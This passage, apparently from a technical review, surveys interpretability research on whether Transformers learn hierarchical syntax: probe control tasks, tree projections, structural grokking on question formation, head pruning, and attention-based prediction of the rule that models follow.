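| Part of speech, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Governing word, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Governing word, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The larger probe found the governing word more often than the bilinear one, but its lead was even larger on the random rule, so its extra accuracy may come from the probe and not from ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks more grammatical. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

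*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the method because a control task always gives "love" the same label, although the word can be a noun or a verb. Pure memorisation is then the best strategy, which makes the control task quite unlike the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. It describes a probe that scored 74% on random labels and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

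For formal languages, giving each symbol a random label is a nearly useless control, because in a grammar with three terminals the probe has only three labels to memorise. The greater danger is that the probe relies on position, since some phrases tend to occur at predictable places in a string. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to a similar problem in language models. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. In a grammar study, this would exchange nonterminals between strings at each position, much like the exchange of trees used as a baseline for attention heads.

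Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, and its results can differ from those of an attention map. The two agreed in the filtering experiments of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, where neither showed the upper levels of the tree once filtering had removed them from the data. But in Allen-Zhu and Li's model with fixed uniform attention, the vectors contained the tree although the attention could not follow it. The construction of Nandakumar and colleagues shows how this can happen, since a simple linear function can separate its nonterminals even though its attention map is the same for every string of a given length.

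### Tree projections

If a model builds up a sentence from smaller phrases, the vector for "red apples" should depend only on those two words, whatever sentence they appear in. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, turned this idea into a measurement that requires no trained probe. For each phrase $p$ in a sentence $S$, they add up the vectors of its words to get $v_p^S$. They then run the model again with a mask that stops those words from attending to anything outside the phrase, which gives a second vector, $\tilde v_p$. The distance between the two is

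$$\text{SCI}(S,p) = 1 - \cos\left(v_p^S,\ \tilde v_p\right).$$

SCI stands for span contextual invariance, although a low value means that the phrase is more independent of its context. The tree projection is the binary tree whose phrases have the lowest total:

$$\hat T(S) = \arg\min_{T}\ \sum_{p \in T}\text{SCI}(S,p).$$

To measure how tree-like the model is, they subtract this minimum from the average total for random trees, then average the difference over all sentences.

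The sentence "red apples shine" has two possible binary trees, one with the phrase "red apples" and one with "apples shine". If the distances for these phrases are 0.1 and 0.5, and the trees are otherwise the same, the first tree fits better. The average over both trees is 0.2 higher than the minimum, so the sentence gets a score of 0.2. If both distances were 0.1, the vectors would depend little on context, but the score would be zero because neither tree would fit better than the other.

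The minimum total is provably an upper limit on the error of the best tree-structured network that could imitate the Transformer's vectors. A low total therefore guarantees that such a network can imitate them well, but a high total does not rule this out.

Murty and colleagues apply the mask only from a certain layer onward. For the main models, they chose the starting layer that made the trees best match the correct syntax, so the match is not fully independent of the correct trees. They search for the tree greedily, splitting the sentence in two at the best point and then doing the same to each part.

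Eight Transformers were trained on tasks that turn sentences or commands into formal outputs. Seven of the eight encoders, the parts that read the input, became more tree-like during training. The trees themselves are less impressive when compared with simpler baseline rules. The table shows F1 scores for the best trees and for these rules.

| Data | Tree projection | Always branching right | Random trees |
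|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, artificial English | 75.6 | 75.2 | 44.9 |
| M-PCFGSET, nested list operations | 46.5 | 58.1 | 26.8 |
| GeoQuery, questions about US geography | 48.0 | 69.7 | 41.0 |

The method beat the rule of always branching right only on COGS, and only by a small margin. A model can thus become more tree-like without following the correct tree. On COGS and GeoQuery, the scores still tracked accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts better than ordinary test accuracy did. On COGS, the accuracy of a trained probe levelled off after about 4,000 steps, while the tree projections kept getting closer to the correct syntax.

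Tree projections make no assumption about what the attention looks like. Murty and colleagues give an example of a Transformer whose computation behaves like a tree even though its attention links don't form one. They consider the opposite case, tree-shaped attention without tree-like computation, impossible. That is true if attention outside the tree is exactly zero, but softmax weights are never exactly zero. Even when a heat map looks like a tree, small weights outside the tree may let in information from the rest of the sentence.

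### Training data that fit two rules

A more direct approach is to see what a model does with sentences that separate a hierarchical rule from a simpler one. The standard task is to turn a statement into a question. During training, a model might see:

- Statement: "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait."
- Question: "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?"

Two rules for turning a statement into a question fit every example in the training data. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The test uses statements with a clause attached to the subject, such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." The linear rule produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" A model scores 0% on the test if it always follows the linear rule and 100%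 if it always follows the hierarchical rule.

The new sentence type is partly familiar, because the training data also include a task of copying such statements. However, this task does not show how to turn them into questions.

Early results on this kind of test were discouraging. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found a strong preference for linear rules. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, argued that such studies had stopped training too early. They trained models with 2 to 10 layers, using ten random seeds for each depth, on three tasks:

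- forming questions
- changing verbs from past to present tense, where the linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun and the hierarchical rule makes it agree with the subject
- predicting closing brackets, with 20 types and a maximum depth of 10

The bracket test used new arrangements of opening and closing brackets. Training lasted 300,000 steps for the English tasks and 400,000 for brackets.

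Accuracy on the new sentences kept rising long after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off. When earlier researchers would have stopped training, the average was below 40% for questions and below 50% for verb tense. By the end, the best depths had reached a little under 90% for questions and a little under 80% for verb tense. Murty and colleagues called this delayed improvement structural grokking, by analogy with networks that start to generalise long after fitting their training data. Models of intermediate depth succeeded most often, and very shallow or very deep ones mostly failed.

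For the two English tasks, they checked which internal measures singled out the successful depth. One was the size of the weights and another was the tree score from tree projections. The third was the sparsity of attention, which they defined through the average entropy of the attention rows:

$$\text{sparsity} = -\,\text{average of } H(a), \qquad H(a) = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j.$$

Weight size and sparsity grew in models of every depth, including those that never generalised. The tree score was highest at the depth that generalised best. This comparison is suggestive, but it covers only three depths for each task.

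The comparison between tree projections and attention maps is also unfair, because entropy measures how concentrated attention is, not where it goes. A head that always attends to the previous token is as sparse as possible but insensitive to grammar. Murty and colleagues did not test whether attention followed the syntax, so their study leaves open whether a better attention score would also have identified the successful models.

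The models' projected trees illustrate the difference between having a structure and using it. The trees came close to the correct syntax in all the models, including those that applied the wrong rule to new sentences. The successful models' computation fitted a tree more closely, and checking only whether the best-fitting tree was correct would have missed this.

A causal mask complicates the method's use on language models. It prevents the words at the start of a sentence from receiving information from later ones, so every phrase that begins there has a distance of exactly zero. Without adjustment, the definition would favour a tree that always branches to the left. That bias cannot have determined these results, because the trees matched English syntax about as well as, or better than, right-branching trees did.

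### Two rules inside one model

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) asked why Transformers would prefer the hierarchical rule. They compared five training objectives on five tasks, with five seeds each. Only language modelling, in which the model predicts every token of the statement and the question, consistently led to strong hierarchical generalization. Its accuracy averaged about 75% on English questions and verb tense. Objectives that scored only the answer usually led to worse generalization, even though nearly all the models were close to perfect on familiar sentences.

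They suggest that a hierarchical grammar is the simplest explanation of whole sentences, even if the linear rule is a simpler way to choose one auxiliary. To test this, they compared grammars by their posterior probability, which rewards a grammar for being short and for fitting the data:

$$P(\text{grammar} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{grammar})\, P(\text{grammar}).$$

Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar had a higher posterior probability than the linear one, but not in a case where the linear grammar's was higher. The training objective may also matter when comparing bracket studies, since some models predict the next bracket and others classify whole strings.

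Ahuja and colleagues then looked for both rules inside a single question-forming model after 15,000 training steps. They pruned its 48 heads in three ways, using gates developed by Voita and colleagues and keeping all other weights frozen.

| Heads kept | Accuracy on new sentences |
|---|---|
| All 48 | 30% |
| Those that preserve performance on the training data | 23% |
| Those that work best on 100 of the new sentences | 100% |
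| Those that work on the training data but fail on the new sentences | 0% |

The last two sets of heads follow opposite rules on new sentences, although both use the same model's weights. The hierarchical set was already there after about 9,000 steps, when the full model scored only 5%. Both sets could still be found for most of training, even as the full model began following the hierarchical rule more often.

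Pruning towards a goal might create the behaviour it appears to find. Two controls make this unlikely. The same procedure failed on networks with random weights, and it found no linear set in models whose training data included 10,000 extra examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, even after a search over 128 pruning settings. However, the pruned models' task was easy, because the pruning loss covered only the first word of the question, which is one of four auxiliaries.

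These pruning experiments select heads by their effect on the output, not by what they attend to. They suggest that predicting a model's behaviour from one attention map is unreliable. At 9,000 steps, a researcher might have found a head with a clear syntactic pattern in a model that nearly always followed the linear rule. The head could have been part of a working hierarchical mechanism that other heads overrode.

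The two-rule picture does not fit every model either. In models with one head per layer, pruning usually found neither set, yet the full models averaged about 70% on new sentences, better than models with four heads per layer. Ahuja and colleagues do not explain this case.

### Why identical models learn different rules

Averages over seeds hide large differences between training runs. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained each set-up from 50 random seeds to find the source of these differences. All the models formed familiar questions perfectly, but on new sentences some followed the hierarchical rule, some followed the linear rule, and some kept switching between the two during training.

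Whether the models learned the hierarchical rule for questions depended on the kind of sentence in the copying task. In a sentence such as "The keys that the bear uses are on the table", one clause is nested inside another, like brackets. All 50 models failed to learn the rule when the copying data had no nested clauses of this kind, but most learned it when every copied sentence had one. The questions in the training data were the same in both cases. Qin and colleagues argue that nested clauses favour a tree structure because the model has to track several subjects and verbs at once and can no longer use nearby words to pair them correctly.

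They measured instability by how much accuracy on new sentences changed between checkpoints, which were 2,000 steps apart:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left|\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|.$$

A run that alternated between 20% and 80% would have a value of 0.6. When the copying data had enough variety, the stable runs settled on one rule and ended near 0% or 100%. Mixtures of nested and simpler sentences produced more unstable runs, and replacing 1% of the nested sentences with simpler ones made hierarchical generalization much less likely.

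The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect. When the nested sentences used fewer than five syntax trees, training was stable but the models did not learn a general rule. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures like those they had copied and did no better than chance on very different ones. Between about 5 and 20 trees, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

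Qin and colleagues did not analyse attention, but their results provide a demanding test for any attention score meant to predict a model's behaviour. Their models had the same architecture and the same accuracy on familiar sentences, so the score would have to reflect differences between seeds. In unstable runs, it would also have to change from one checkpoint to the next.

Later papers study hierarchical generalization in other settings. *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (2025) trained models on strings from a probabilistic grammar and found that they first memorised the training strings, then generalised to similar ones, and finally handled new combinations of rules. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) applied the two-rule test to networks with a built-in stack.

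### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues compared attention on familiar data with behaviour on new data. Besides their bracket classifiers, they analysed 79 question-forming models that were trained with the procedure of Qin and colleagues and differed essentially only in their random seeds. In each model, they looked for a head in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its weight on the main clause's auxiliary just before the model produced the question. A head counted if it did this in at least 80% of familiar sentences.

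Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and about 76% of those mostly followed the hierarchical rule on new sentences. The reported figures imply that only about 40% of the other 20 did. Models with the head were therefore more likely to follow the rule, but its presence was not a reliable predictor, since about two thirds of all the models mostly followed the rule.

The definition of the head is also weak, because in the familiar sentences the main clause's auxiliary is always the first auxiliary. A head that attended only to the first auxiliary, as the linear rule requires, would pass the test. Its association with hierarchical behaviour is real, but the attention map alone does not show that the head had identified the main clause.

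Li and colleagues counted a bracket classifier as following the nesting rule if it classified more than half of the new strings by that rule. Among the 180 classifiers with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the rule, but 32% of those that followed the rule had no such head. The rule-following models without one may have used nearly uniform attention, as in the constructions of Wen and colleagues.

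Li and colleagues also tested how well they could rank models that were not used to fit the predictor. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
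| Number of layers, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar combinations of depth and weight decay, the rule was easier to predict from how the model was trained than from its attention. Attention became useful when the combination was new. But statistics that ignore nesting, such as the largest attention weight and the average position of the attention, did at least as well as the hierarchical head. Attention on familiar strings therefore carried information about the rule, but researchers could use it for prediction without recognising a tree in it.

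Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket models used their hierarchical heads by making the attention uniform in every head. On familiar strings, accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average. On new strings, the effect depended on the kind of head. Models with heads that attended to violations, the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, followed the nesting rule less often after the change. Other heads attended to violations if the string ended in one and to the other positions if it didn't. Models with these heads followed the rule more often, so their original attention seems to have hindered them.

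This reversal appeared when Li and colleagues classified heads by their attention on the new strings. When they instead used attention on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, flattening the attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds of head. So the heads that predicted the rule were generally not the ones that worked against it. A quarter of the heads classified as the second kind on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones.

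In the question-forming models, flattening the attention of the heads that had predicted hierarchical behaviour changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Other heads may have compensated, or the flattened heads may have been by-products of learning the rule. Li and colleagues conclude from the bracket results that an ablation that doesn't change a model's behaviour is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism, because the model may have backups that work on only some kinds of input.
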